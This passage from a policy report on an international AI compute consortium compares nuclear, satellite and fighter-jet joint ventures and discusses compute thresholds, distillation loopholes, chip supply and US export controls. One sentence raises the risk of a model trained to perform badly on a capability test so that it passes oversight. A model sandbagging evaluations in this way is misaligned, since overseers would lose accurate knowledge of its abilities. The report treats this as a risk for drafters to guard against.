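| What a partner can do if it disagrees | Veto exports, at the risk of exclusion | Negotiate a smaller stake or stop paying |
| What went wrong | Designs leaked through one partner's subcontractor | One partner lost its fuel and waited 12 years for its money |
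| Nearest AI equivalent | Data centres in several states, each with a copy of the weights | One training site with access shares |

Each of Urenco's partners could have continued without the others, which made them hard to coerce but also hard to restrain. Eurodif's foreign partners depended on France, which made the technology safer but did not protect their investment.

Urenco had chosen the better technology. In 2003 Areva, the French company that ran Eurodif, announced that it would replace the diffusion plant with centrifuges and develop them in a 50:50 venture with Urenco, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. France joined the three governments in a new treaty on centrifuge technology, which took effect in July 2006. The two companies kept competing to sell enriched uranium. If all the Europeans had followed France in the early 1970s, Europe might have had no centrifuge industry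 for France to turn to. This supports leaving partners free to pursue different technical approaches, at least until experience shows which works best.

### What this implies for shared AI compute

An AI consortium will probably need to train its largest models at one site, as Eurodif enriched uranium at one plant, and run the finished models at several data centres, as Urenco runs several plants.

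At the training site, the partners should avoid Iran's position of having paid in advance for a product that the host can withhold. The regular copies that protect the partners if the site is seized would also help here, if the partners paid in instalments as each copy arrived. The partners' own engineers should work at the site and see enough of the method to judge the next investment.

Once several states hold copies of the model, the danger is a leak like Khan's. The weakest point may again be a contractor, such as a cloud company or a firm that adapts the model for hospitals. The agreement should bind contractors directly and require a partner to report a suspected leak within days. It should also let the other partners take part in the investigation, which the Treaty of Almelo does not provide for.

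The partners should agree on rules for serving outside customers before they hand out copies of the model weights. In the Brazil dispute, the Dutch could at least attach conditions to uranium that left their own plant. But a partner with the weights could serve a foreign government from its own data centre, and only questions and answers would need to cross a border.

### Where the parallel fails

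The biggest difference between uranium enrichment and shared computing is that inspectors can weigh uranium. Genton explains that a plant needs 6.8 tonnes of natural uranium to make one tonne of fuel with 3% uranium-235, and has 5.8 tonnes left over. The natural uranium contains about 47.6 kilograms of uranium-235 and the fuel contains 30, so the leftovers must contain 17.6. If inspectors find only 10 kilograms there, either the records are wrong or somebody has taken material.

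Model weights can't be tallied like uranium, because a partner can copy them in minutes without changing the original. Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty would be hard to apply to a model, because the same weights can serve a hospital and an air force at once. Chips, electricity and GPU-hours are closer to uranium because an operator can count them, so inspection methods for AI start with the machines.

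Because a model can be copied, an AI consortium also does not need to divide its product among its members. Each member can have the whole model, and only the computing power to run it remains scarce. Eurodif's partners had to share out their uranium because fuel burned in a Spanish reactor could not be used in a Belgian one.

The Treaty of Almelo's limit on commercial work also fits AI badly. A laboratory with a few test centrifuges cannot supply power stations, so outsiders can usually tell enrichment research from commercial enrichment by the size of the operation. But a company can start selling access to an AI model the day after a university finishes training it for research, without changing the weights.

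Khan's drawings are more like model weights than uranium is, because he could take the knowledge without anything going missing. But Pakistan, like Britain before it, still needed years to build a plant, which gave other countries some chance to intervene, whereas stolen weights would allow no such delay.

But they lose their value much sooner. Inspectors found centrifuges derived from Khan's designs in Iran and Libya almost 30 years after he left the Netherlands. Eurodif's plant started in 1979 and was due to run until the end of 2012 under an agreement that AREVA (2010) announced. Treaty periods that suited such equipment are too long for AI. The two waiting periods for new research at Urenco total eight months, during which the computing power of newly sold chips grows about 1.8-fold at Epoch AI's rate. Ten years without a right to leave would outlast several generations of chips and models.

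## Precedent: satellites and aircraft

Urenco's partners promised not to enrich uranium commercially outside their joint company. The members of Intelsat, Airbus and the main Western fighter programmes made weaker promises or none, and several of them backed a competing product. A competing project can take money, engineers or customers from the joint programme. It can also lead the other partners to offer its owner better terms to stay. If the joint programme fails, the competing project can supply the partners with working technology.

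### Intelsat's rule on separate systems

Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964 began with the members' wish "to establish a single global commercial communications satellite system". According to Hadar (1991), in *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements*, this phrase appeared only in the preamble, and no operative article forbade a rival system. Forethought, by contrast, describes regional systems as disallowed under these terms. American negotiators had proposed an article that would have kept members out of any other commercial system, but they withdrew it after the Europeans replied that it was unnecessary because they had already ruled out joining one. Hadar considers the European argument rhetorical and thinks they wanted to keep their options open.

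American control of rockets was a greater obstacle than the preamble. A European satellite system would need either an American launch or a European rocket that did not yet exist. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a directive against any help that would significantly encourage other countries to develop their own communications satellites.

Intelsat's own committee was more permissive. In May 1968 it unanimously approved Canada's plan for a domestic system after checking only that the two systems were technically compatible. Article XIV of the permanent agreement, in force from 1973, turned this practice into a procedure:

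| Type of separate system | Who assessed it | What they assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic public services | Board of governors | Technical compatibility |
| International public services | Assembly of member states, advised by the board | Technical compatibility, "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, and effects on direct links between members |
| Specialised services, such as weather or navigation | Assembly, advised by the board | Technical compatibility |
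| Systems solely for national security | Nobody | Nothing |

The assessors had six months, and their findings were only recommendations. The United States had wanted binding findings, and it partly achieved this through its launch policy. In October 1970 it offered to launch a European system unless Intelsat found against the system. The Europeans took this to mean that opponents would need two-thirds of the assembly, or 52 of the 77 members at the time, so 26 supporters would be enough to protect a project. In February 1971 the United States instead required two-thirds in favour, which raised the number of supporters a project needed from 26 to 52. It later added that it would treat the vote as binding when it decided whether to provide a rocket. A state that controls the supply of chips could likewise turn a consortium's advice about a national AI model into a veto.

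The members also disagreed about what counted as significant harm. American officials thought a European system would do measurable but tolerable damage if it carried only television outside Europe, but unacceptable damage if it also carried telephone calls there. France wanted a "region" to include French-speaking Africa. The technical test has little relevance to AI, because training a model on one set of chips does not interfere with another set. The economic test is more relevant, since a national model could take paying customers from the joint one. Anyone drafting such a test for AI would face the same argument about how much loss to allow.

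Separate systems took little business from Intelsat at first. According to Forethought, it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Regional systems began to compete with it in the 1980s, and in the 1990s it lost telephone traffic between fixed points to fibre-optic cables, which Article XIV did not cover. Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices there, and because its rules banned price discrimination, it had to cut them in poor countries too. Its members privatised it in 2001.

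### What Symphonie cost and what it won

France and West Germany tested Intelsat's tolerance early. In June 1967 they merged their national satellite projects into one, Symphonie, and agreed to split the costs and contracts equally. Belgium later took a 4% share.

The CIA memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) describes the trouble this caused. The expected cost rose from $40 million to almost $130 million in three years, nearly two-thirds of what all the members of Intelsat had budgeted for Intelsat's first phase. The launch date slipped from late 1969 to mid-1973. The partners took 16 months to choose a contractor, then added two German companies to the winning group to give Germany an equal share of the electronics. They reassigned work several times to restore the balance. The satellite also had to be light enough for Europa II, a rocket that several European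 states were developing together, so the designers gave it two transmitting antennas instead of three.

Symphonie still improved the Europeans' position in Intelsat, though its effect on the rules is clearer than its effect on contracts. Intelsat accepted regional systems in its permanent agreement under pressure from Symphonie's backers, Japan and other European states. Companies outside the United States won none of the procurement for Intelsat's first generation of satellites, 6% for the third and between 28% and 37% for the fourth. The CIA saw this as some evidence that building a rival had won Europe more contracts, but the share may also have risen because European companies were becoming more capable. In the early 1970s Intelsat still spent 92% of its money in the United States, which supplied 52% of its capital.

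### The launch terms and the Ariane rocket

In October 1968 NASA offered to launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellite was experimental. The project's directors took this as a refusal to launch a commercial successor and stayed with Europa II. That rocket failed in November 1971, and its sponsors cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union could not offer a launch before 1976, so the partners returned to NASA.

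In the June 1974 agreement, France and West Germany confirmed that Symphonie was experimental and promised to follow Intelsat's decisions if they ever put it into regular service. NASA launched the two satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* describes the terms as a ban on all commercial use. The agreement allowed commercial service that followed Intelsat's decisions, but the satellites never entered it.

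The rocket maker ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* traces the Ariane programme to this episode, and specifically to a "draconian non-compete clause". European ministers approved Ariane on 31 July 1973, eleven months before the launch agreement, so the agreement's final terms cannot have been the cause. But NASA had stated its basic condition in 1968, and President Nixon had again tied launches to Intelsat's rules in October 1972. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, believed Europe would never have approved Ariane if the Americans had sold the two launches without special conditions.

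The American terms probably strengthened the French case for a European rocket without deciding the matter alone. France had supported such a rocket throughout the 1960s, and the failure of Europa left Europe without one. Ministers reached a deal only because it also included a laboratory for the American space shuttle, which West Germany wanted, and a maritime satellite, which Britain wanted.

France's national rocket work played a more direct role in rescuing the joint programme. Ariane's engineers drew on experience with Diamant, a French rocket that had put a satellite into orbit in 1965, and chose a simple design to avoid another failure. Ariane first flew in December 1979, more than six years after its approval, and by the mid-1990s it had most of the commercial launch market. An AI consortium that lost its supplier could also use a national laboratory's experience, but six years would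 be too long to wait.

### Airbus and Britain's two departures

Britain, France and West Germany agreed in September 1967 to build a 300-seat airliner, the A300. Britain and France each took 37.5% of the airframe programme and West Germany took 25%. The British company Rolls-Royce was to lead development of a new engine, the RB207.

In March 1968 Rolls-Royce won a larger contract to supply a different engine, the RB211, for the Lockheed TriStar, an American airliner. It could not afford to develop two very large engines at once, so it put its effort into the RB211. This was a clear case of drain, because the joint airliner had no other engine of the right size.

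In December 1968 the partners responded with a smaller version of the aircraft, with about 250 seats, which could use engines that manufacturers were already developing for American airliners. The change cut the programme's cost and made it independent of Rolls-Royce. The A300 first flew in October 1972 with engines from General Electric. Losing the RB207 therefore improved the project, but only because the partners could change suppliers. EFAI would need similar freedom if AMD, its founding chip partner, gave priority to a larger customer.

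The British government left Airbus in April 1969, doubtful that the A300 would sell. The British Aircraft Corporation then proposed its own 245-seat aircraft, the Three-Eleven, to compete with the A300 for the same airlines. The Three-Eleven needed public money, but in December 1970 the government refused both to fund it and to rejoin Airbus. Two months later the cost of the RB211 engine bankrupted Rolls-Royce, and the state had to take the company over. The engine later became a success, so Rolls-Royce's choice would have looked much worse in 1971 than it did 20 years later.

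Hawker Siddeley, another British company, stayed in the programme after its government left. It had designed the A300's wings, and its French and German partners did not want to start again. The company put about £35 million of its own money into the work, and the West German government lent a similar amount. This private stake saved Airbus a costly delay and kept British engineers involved.

British Aerospace, which had absorbed Hawker Siddeley's aircraft business, joined Airbus in January 1979 with a 20% share. That was little more than half of Britain's original share in the airframe, but Britain had avoided much of the early risk. A consortium can copy this arrangement by contracting directly with important companies and laboratories, so that they can keep taking part if their government withdraws. This works less well for AI if the departing state can use export controls to stop its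 companies from participating.

### The F-35's tiers of partnership

The American-led F-35 fighter programme sold influence in three levels. Its foreign partners joined the development phase in 2001 and 2002 on roughly these terms:

| Level | Partners | Promised contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | $2 billion |
| 2 | Italy and the Netherlands | $1 billion and $800 million |
| 3 | Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark | $125–175 million each |

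A higher level gave a partner more staff in the programme office and more influence on the design. It did not guarantee work for the partner's companies, which had to compete for contracts on value. Competition avoided the constant reassignments that delayed Symphonie, but some partners complained that their companies won too little work.

Britain's dispute was about control of the finished aircraft. It wanted enough technical information, including software source code, to maintain and upgrade its jets without American permission. Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told American senators in March 2006 that Britain would not buy the aircraft without this information. President Bush and Prime Minister Blair announced in May that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its jets, and Britain signed the production agreement that December. In 2009, however, an American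 programme official told Reuters that no partner would receive the source code. Britain and Australia instead share a laboratory in Florida, where staff update the data files that the aircraft uses to recognise threats.

Britain had no comparable fighter of its own, so its threat to leave won a broad promise but not the code. Israel, which never joined at any of the three partnership levels, got permission to install its own electronic warfare and communications equipment. How much a partner pays is therefore a poor guide to how much freedom it will have. An AI partner that holds the model's weights would be in a better position than Britain, because it could adapt the model itself.

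The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019 over an independent purchase rather than independent development. The first parts of a Russian S-400 air defence system had arrived in Turkey days earlier, and American officials feared that the system's radar could help Russia learn to detect the F-35. Turkey had planned to buy about 100 jets, and its companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. The Pentagon expected to spend $500–600 million on moving this work elsewhere.

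Turkey already had a national fighter project, now called Kaan, to fall back on. But Kaan did not fly until February 2024, and it used American engines, so Turkey remained exposed to American export controls. A national AI programme that runs on imported chips has the same weakness. Dangerous outside equipment is a separate problem from competing research, so an exemption for research should not be read as permission to connect any supplier's hardware to the joint system.

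### The collapse of FCAS

France and Germany launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017 to replace France's Rafale fighters and the Eurofighters that Germany and Spain use. The programme combined a crewed fighter with drones and a "combat cloud", a network linking them. In 2019 Dassault of France and Airbus agreed that Dassault would lead the fighter and Airbus the drones and cloud. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* explains that Spain's entry upset this arrangement because Airbus now represented two of the three states, while Dassault still insisted on effective control of the fighter. The companies also disagreed about the division of work and intellectual property.

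On 8 June 2026 the two governments gave up the joint fighter. A German official quoted in AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026) said the leaders had concluded the companies would never agree. The governments still plan to continue the combat cloud. Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, said in November that the founders had thought too much about ideology and too little about organisation and contracts. He denied that governments were to blame, but France needed an aircraft that could land on a carrier and carry nuclear weapons, and Germany needed neither, so the governments had given the companies incompatible tasks.

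France can leave more easily because Dassault has continued to develop the Rafale. According to UA.News' *France to develop Rafale successor independently after FCAS closure*, the new French fighter will reuse FCAS research on stealth, drones and communications. Éric Trappier, Dassault's chief executive, thinks development could cost less than €50 billion, but he has an interest in a low estimate. The French air force expects the aircraft to fly conventional missions from 2040.

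Dassault's independent strength let it refuse a compromise and did not discipline any of the partners. It has also given France a fallback, while Germany has had to look for one. Two days after the joint fighter project ended, Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026) reported on a replacement group led by Airbus. An AI consortium can also learn from the part of FCAS that survived. Partners can keep sharing a network and common standards after they stop sharing the main product, if they have designed the two to work separately.

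### GCAP and the German application

The rival Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) began in December 2022, when Britain, Italy and Japan combined their own plans for a new fighter, so much of its starting knowledge came from the partners' independent work. An intergovernmental organisation in Reading, England, manages the programme, and Edgewing develops the aircraft. Britain's BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company own Edgewing in equal shares. Edgewing received a contract for £686 million in April 2026 and another for £4.6 billion in July, which funds 18 months of design work, according to 24tv.ua's *Великобритания, Италия и Япония выделили 4,6 миллиарда фунтов на истребитель шестого поколения*.

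GCAP has a carve-out for drones. Each state will decide for itself which uncrewed aircraft fly with the fighter, as UA.News' *Britain, Italy and Japan confirm GCAP participation* reports, and Japan is reportedly considering Boeing's Australian-built Ghost Bat. This resembles an AI consortium with a common base model and national derivatives. The two fighter programmes differ in other respects too:

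| | FCAS | GCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the fighter's design | Dassault as leader, with Airbus representing two states | One company with three equal owners |
| Freedom to modify | Unresolved disputes over intellectual property | A stated Japanese aim from the start; each state chooses its own drones |
| Exports | A Franco-German agreement of 2019 limited the grounds for blocking a partner's sales | Japan relaxed its export ban for the fighter in 2024, but its cabinet must approve each sale |
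| Position in late 2026 | Joint fighter abandoned; combat cloud continues | Design under way; aircraft due in 2035 |

Germany is exploring membership of GCAP. Britain's defence minister, Wes Streeting, has said that Britain, Italy and Japan must decide together and has acknowledged risks to the timetable, according to Європейська правда's *Німеччина вивчає можливість приєднатися до проєкту винищувача Британії, Італії та Японії* (2026). *Italy Backs Germany's GCAP Full Membership Ambitions* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that Italy supports full membership, with observer status as a first step to speed up entry. Canada is already an observer. Edgewing's chief executive says that more industrial partners need not cause undue delay, but Aviation Week's *GCAP Program Faces ‘Trade-Offs’ If More Partner Nations Enter* forecasts compromises. Pistorius concedes that German entry could mean a lengthy revision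 of contracts that took the partners years to negotiate.

Germany has alternatives to joining GCAP. Internal assessments reportedly favour working with Sweden and Spain (Satam, 2026, *Germany ‘Exploring’ GCAP Entry with UK, Reports Say*), and the Airbus-led project remains possible. The German government plans to decide in the first quarter of 2027. GCAP's partners would save money if Germany joined, but they have reason to settle export rights first, because Germany blocked a British sale of Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia for years before dropping its objection in January 2024.

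GCAP's carve-out has not yet drawn resources away from the programme. But the evidence is thin, because the partners have not built the aircraft or tried to sell it, and disputes over exports and upgrades usually come later.

### Failed consortia and the historical record

Successful programmes are overrepresented in this history because abandoned consortia leave no company to write about them. ArianeGroup and Airbus publish accounts of their origins in which early obstacles led to later success. The CIA's figures on Symphonie's cost became public only in 2011.

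This can make rival projects look more useful than they are. Suppose ten consortia each face a partner's competing project, and six collapse as a result. If the other four improve and survive, a historian who studies only the survivors will conclude that competition always helps. A list of all the comparable programmes, including the failures, gives a fairer picture. These are the main joint European combat aircraft since 1965, with GCAP including Japan:

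| Programme | Partners at the start | National rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar, 1965 | Britain, France | Dassault's own fighters | Built, but the French navy chose a Dassault aircraft |
| Anglo-French Variable Geometry aircraft, 1965 | Britain, France | Dassault's Mirage G | France left in 1967 and the project ended |
| Tornado, 1969 | Britain, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands | None beyond early studies | The Netherlands soon left; the others built it |
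| Eurofighter, 1983 | Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Spain | Dassault's Rafale | France left in 1985; the others built it |
| FCAS, 2017 | France, Germany, later Spain | Dassault's fighter expertise and the Rafale | Joint fighter abandoned in 2026 |
| GCAP, 2022 | Britain, Italy, Japan | None since the partners merged their plans | In development |

France left or ended three of the four programmes in which Dassault had an alternative. The two programmes without a strong national rival have kept their main partners so far. This suggests that a partner able to build the whole product alone is a greater risk to a consortium than one with a smaller independent project.

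Six programmes are too few to prove this, especially since the same company is the rival in all four troubled cases. France also wanted aircraft for its carriers and nuclear forces, and it valued the freedom to export without a partner's consent. It might have left even if Dassault had been weaker, though replacing the joint aircraft would then have been harder. Drafters of an AI consortium's terms should therefore ask whether a partner with a strong national developer also wants a different kind of model from the others. If it does, limiting its independent work will not remove the disagreement.

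## Writing the clause on independent work

A carve-out should be clear enough for someone who took no part in the negotiations to tell whether the agreement allows a particular training run, data centre or chip order. The Treaty of Almelo relied largely on the word "commercial", which fits AI badly, and the Quebec Agreement had no rule. An AI agreement can set limits by training size, by the number of chips a partner holds, by purpose, by layer of technology, by a list of existing projects or by date. Each kind of limit has its own loophole, so a workable clause combines several.

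### Limits on training size

> A partner may train models with up to 10^27 FLOP. It needs the consortium's approval for anything larger.

Partners can apply a limit on training compute before a run starts. Belfield accepts that a limit on dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. He writes that 10^26 FLOP had become the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny by 2024, although the EU's AI Act uses 10^25.

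The sample clause does not specify whose training counts. Forethought's draft treaty has the same gap, because it binds "member countries" but companies carry out nearly all large training runs. American export rules have a better test. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a rule of November 2026 covers any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a listed country. A consortium could use the same wording to decide which partner is responsible for a company.

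#### Forethought's two conditions

Besides approval, Forethought requires oversight to verify that a model above the limit cannot "meaningfully automate AI R&D". This condition addresses breakout, because a partner whose model can do AI research could use it to build the next model faster.

The proposal describes the rule in three ways. Its summary has members ban all frontier training outside the project, its main table bans only frontier models for AI research, and the treaty text allows large training runs with approval. A state with a national AI company would find the first version unacceptable and the third tolerable, so drafters should settle on one wording early.

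The test of ability is also too vague. Almost any strong general model can write software, including software for training other models, so overseers who wanted to refuse a run could always find a reason. A comparison would be easier to apply. The consortium could give the new model and the latest joint model the same research tasks and the same number of GPU-hours, and approve the new one if it did no better. A developer might train its model to do badly on the test, so the testers would need permission to adjust the model.

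The larger gap is below the limit, where a partner could train a specialised model for AI research with 5 × 10^26 FLOP without needing approval or oversight. If the consortium cares about this ability, it should test any model that a partner builds mainly for AI research, whatever its size.

#### How a fixed limit weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a training run of 10^27 FLOP achieves what would have taken 27 times as much computing power, or 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, at the start.

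A threefold gain in efficiency each year is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table shows what this range means for a limit of 10^27 FLOP.

| Time in which compute needs halve | Gain per year | What 10^27 FLOP achieves after three years, in starting-year FLOP | Limit that would be as strict as at the start |
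|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 2.3 × 10^28 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 1.5 × 10^29 | 6.8 × 10^24 |

The estimate covers only the initial training of models from 2012 to 2023, so it misses later improvements in post-training. A drafter in late 2026 should treat three-fold as a cautious assumption.

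Forethought would let the joint organisation change the limit as algorithms improve, but does not specify by how much. Belfield expects such limits to rise, so that they continue to affect only a few of the largest models. But more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower them. Partners can decide whether to raise or lower the limit only if they know its purpose.

If the concern is dangerous abilities, the limit has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved three-fold a year, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would fall to 1.1 × 10^26 after two years, which is less than the 1.4 × 10^26 that EFAI's founders are considering for a single year. The consortium would have to measure efficiency, which it could do by training a small reference model to the same test score every year and comparing the compute used. If that compute fell from 10^22 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP, the limit would also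 fall by 60%. This is only a rough guide, because some improvements help large models more than small ones, and partners have reason to hide their best methods.

If the partners mainly fear that one of them will overtake the others, they can set the limit as a share of the compute used to train the newest joint model. If the limit is one-fifth and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a partner would need about a year and a half of algorithmic progress to match that model. By then the joint laboratory should have a newer one. If it does not, the limit would keep every partner behind a failing programme, so the limit should lapse when the laboratory has released no new model for a stated period.

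#### Split runs, distillation and later training

A developer can evade a limit on a "training run" by stopping at 9 × 10^26 FLOP, saving the weights and starting a new run from them the next day. Two partners can also train separate models and merge them. The clause should therefore count everything that went into the final weights:

total = compute for this training + compute in any earlier model it started from + compute used to generate its training data

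The total should count reinforcement learning, including the attempts the model makes while it learns. Otherwise a partner could use as much computing power after initial training as during it and reach almost twice the limit.

Distillation is harder to handle. A developer distils a model by training another one on its answers. Suppose a partner uses a joint model with 400 billion weights to write one trillion tokens, then trains a model with 70 billion weights on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on one takes about six:

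(2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^12) + (6 × 7 × 10^10 × 10^12) ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than 1/800 of Forethought's limit, and a thousand H100s could do it in about five weeks. The smaller model could acquire many of the joint model's skills, though it would not match it overall.

If the clause counts the joint model's training compute toward the total for each national version, every version will exceed the limit. If it leaves this compute out, partners can distill the joint model and use almost none of their limit. A separate allowance for work that builds on the joint model avoids both results. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 treat an altered model as new if the alteration took more than a third of the original training compute. A consortium that worries about breakout should set its allowance lower than that. For a joint model of 10^27 FLOP, even a tenth would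 leave a departing partner 10^26 FLOP to improve its copy.

Limits on training don't cover the compute a finished model uses when it answers. A partner with many chips can let a model work for hours on each problem or run thousands of copies, so some agreements will also need a limit on chips.

### Limits on total compute

> Once a partner has delivered its agreed contribution, it may keep up to 20,000 H100-equivalents for independent work.

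A government could stay within this limit by letting companies own the chips instead. Domyn, the Italian company that leads EUROPA, has its own cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026). At the peak speeds used above, that is about 13,000 H100-equivalents, almost two-thirds of the sample clause's allowance. The limit would have little effect if it excluded these chips, but counting them against Italy's allowance would require the Italian government to restrict a private company.

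The American rule of November 2026 shows how to close other gaps. It counts computing power that a company can use, including through an intermediary, whether or not the company owns the chips. It also adds up "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites that operate as a single pooled resource through a physical or digital connection. A partner therefore could not avoid the limit by splitting a cluster in two.

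The rule measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used. Its limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). TPP is simpler than EuroHPC JU's formula, but it ignores how quickly a chip can read data, so it understates the performance of chips with fast memory.

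The condition at the start of the sample clause may be more useful than the number, because it protects the joint programme from a shortage without forcing a partner that has contributed its share to leave chips unused.

### Limits by purpose

> A partner may do any AI work for its armed forces and intelligence services outside the joint programme.

Under this wording, a defence ministry could pay for a large general model and let a national company sell it to banks, because "defence" describes only the buyer of a model whose weights are useful to many others. An exemption for science has the same weakness.

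A small exemption in the American rule has stricter wording. It covers recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, only if the operator has "exclusively designed and exclusively used" them for that purpose, and the operator must file a report. A defence exemption could likewise require the partner to declare each run in advance and use the model only for defence. If the partner later released a civilian version, the ordinary limit would apply to all the compute used since the first day of training. The partner could keep the model's abilities secret and declare only the size and dates of each run.

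### Limits by layer

> Partners build base models only through the consortium. Each may build chips, data centres and applications alone.

This division suits a federation such as Project Tapestry. However, a partner could exploit it by adapting a model so extensively that the result is a new base model. A cap on additional training, like the Commission's one-third, would set a numerical boundary between the two.

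A partner barred from building base models could still rent its data centre to an outside company that builds them, and perhaps buy the resulting model. The clause should therefore also cover large training runs that anyone carries out on a partner's territory. That would require national law, since a state cannot bind private data centre operators merely by signing an agreement with other states.

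### Existing projects and time limits

> The projects listed in the annex may continue. The limits on other work apply for five years.

If the annex lists exempt projects only by name, a partner could use an entry to exempt almost anything. Germany, for example, could list SPRIND's competition and then claim that the entry covered everything the winning laboratories did afterwards. Every entry should state the project's owner, purpose, maximum compute and end date, and a new generation of the model should count as a new project. The partners should also close the list on the day negotiations begin, or each of them will start projects during the talks to get them exempted.

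Deadlines can also be postponed shortly before they fall due. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the American agency that licenses exports of civilian technology, replaced a deadline of 13 April 2026 in its rules for chip designers with a later one, and scheduled the change for publication on 9 April. A consortium should require every partner's consent to postpone a deadline.

A transition period should be short enough to suit the pace of AI development. The November rule gives data centres that already serve restricted customers 90 days to obtain a licence. It applies the old rules to goods already in transit if they arrive within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A consortium could similarly let a partner finish a training run already under way if it ends within 90 days.

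### Why chip-making partners resist exclusivity

A consortium might ask a partner's chip companies to sell only to consortium members, or to design AI chips only through the joint programme. The companies would have good commercial reasons to refuse, because a chip costs about the same to design however many they sell. If a design costs €500 million and the company sells only the 11,400 processors that EFAI's hours represent, it has to recover about €44,000 of that cost from each one, compared with €500 if it sells a million.

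A supplier that serves only the consortium also depends on the consortium's budget, which several parliaments vote on each year. It would lose the experience it gains from other customers. European chip designers have few customers to lose. They earn less than 1% of worldwide chip design revenue, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €525m plan to tackle Europe's chip design crisis*.

Independent design also lets partners test several approaches. In September 2026 the German and Dutch innovation agencies announced a €40 million competition for teams that use AI to design processors for training and running models. According to IO+'s *Dutch and German agencies pool €40M to speed up AI chip design* (2026), seven teams will receive €2.6 million each, and the best three will receive another €7 million each about eight months later. The EU's €525 million design platform also offers young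 companies grants of up to €16 million to bring a chip to market. Neither sum would pay for a rival to Nvidia's best processors, but the designs could later give a consortium a second supplier.

Exclusivity would also make it harder to attract a manufacturer. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's envoy for industrial AI, wants Europe to make the most advanced chips. HeadTopics' *EU-Blaupause* summarises two options from his plan, which are to attract a foreign contract manufacturer or to found a European company that licenses the leading manufacturers' processes. Developing a wholly European process below 2 nanometres would be expensive and slow. A foreign manufacturer would be very unlikely to build a plant for one public laboratory, or to license its process to a company that could sell only to that laboratory.

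A consortium that needs chips can ask for priority instead. Conditions that the American government published in the Federal Register in January 2026 for certain chip sales to China show how to write this. The exporter must not divert factory capacity away from American users, and its shipments to China may not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. For a consortium, the rule on capacity could become:

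> A partner's chip companies may sell to anyone. They deliver the consortium's orders within normal delivery times and do not give other customers the factory capacity reserved for these orders.

The 50% cap would not work, because the consortium is a small buyer. If it ordered 10,000 chips, the company could sell only 5,000 to everyone else. The partners should also define "normal delivery times" as a number of weeks and sign a contract directly with the company, since a government's promise does not bind a private supplier.

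### Export controls as an outside veto

These promises cover only what partners allow one another, so a state outside the consortium that controls the chips can still stop the partners from keeping a promise.

#### The rule that never took effect

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to control the worldwide spread of AI chips with its "AI Diffusion Rule", which required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere but largely exempted 18 allies. The list in Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) includes five of the seven countries that later founded EFAI, but not Poland or Luxembourg. Under the rule, a consortium of the seven would therefore have had two classes of member, even if its own statutes treated them equally.

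The rule also controlled the export of unpublished weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A related provision extended this control to some models trained abroad. A run using all of EFAI's planned hours for one year would exceed 10^26 operations, so the American rule might have applied to a European model unless the laboratory published the weights.

BIS announced in May 2025, before most of the rule's obligations began, that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. For those 18 months, companies knew that the old rule would not apply but did not know what would replace it. A consortium that signs a five-year agreement should expect similar changes while the agreement is in force.

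A companion rule survived, and its central presumption is that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless an "approved" or "authorized" company vouches that it is not, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents this as a way to help chip factories and packaging companies comply with export rules. The presumption also makes a chip designer's access to a factory depend on the designer's status with an American agency.

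#### The rules of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries because they are not allowed to buy them. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give such companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under an American arms embargo. If the data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.

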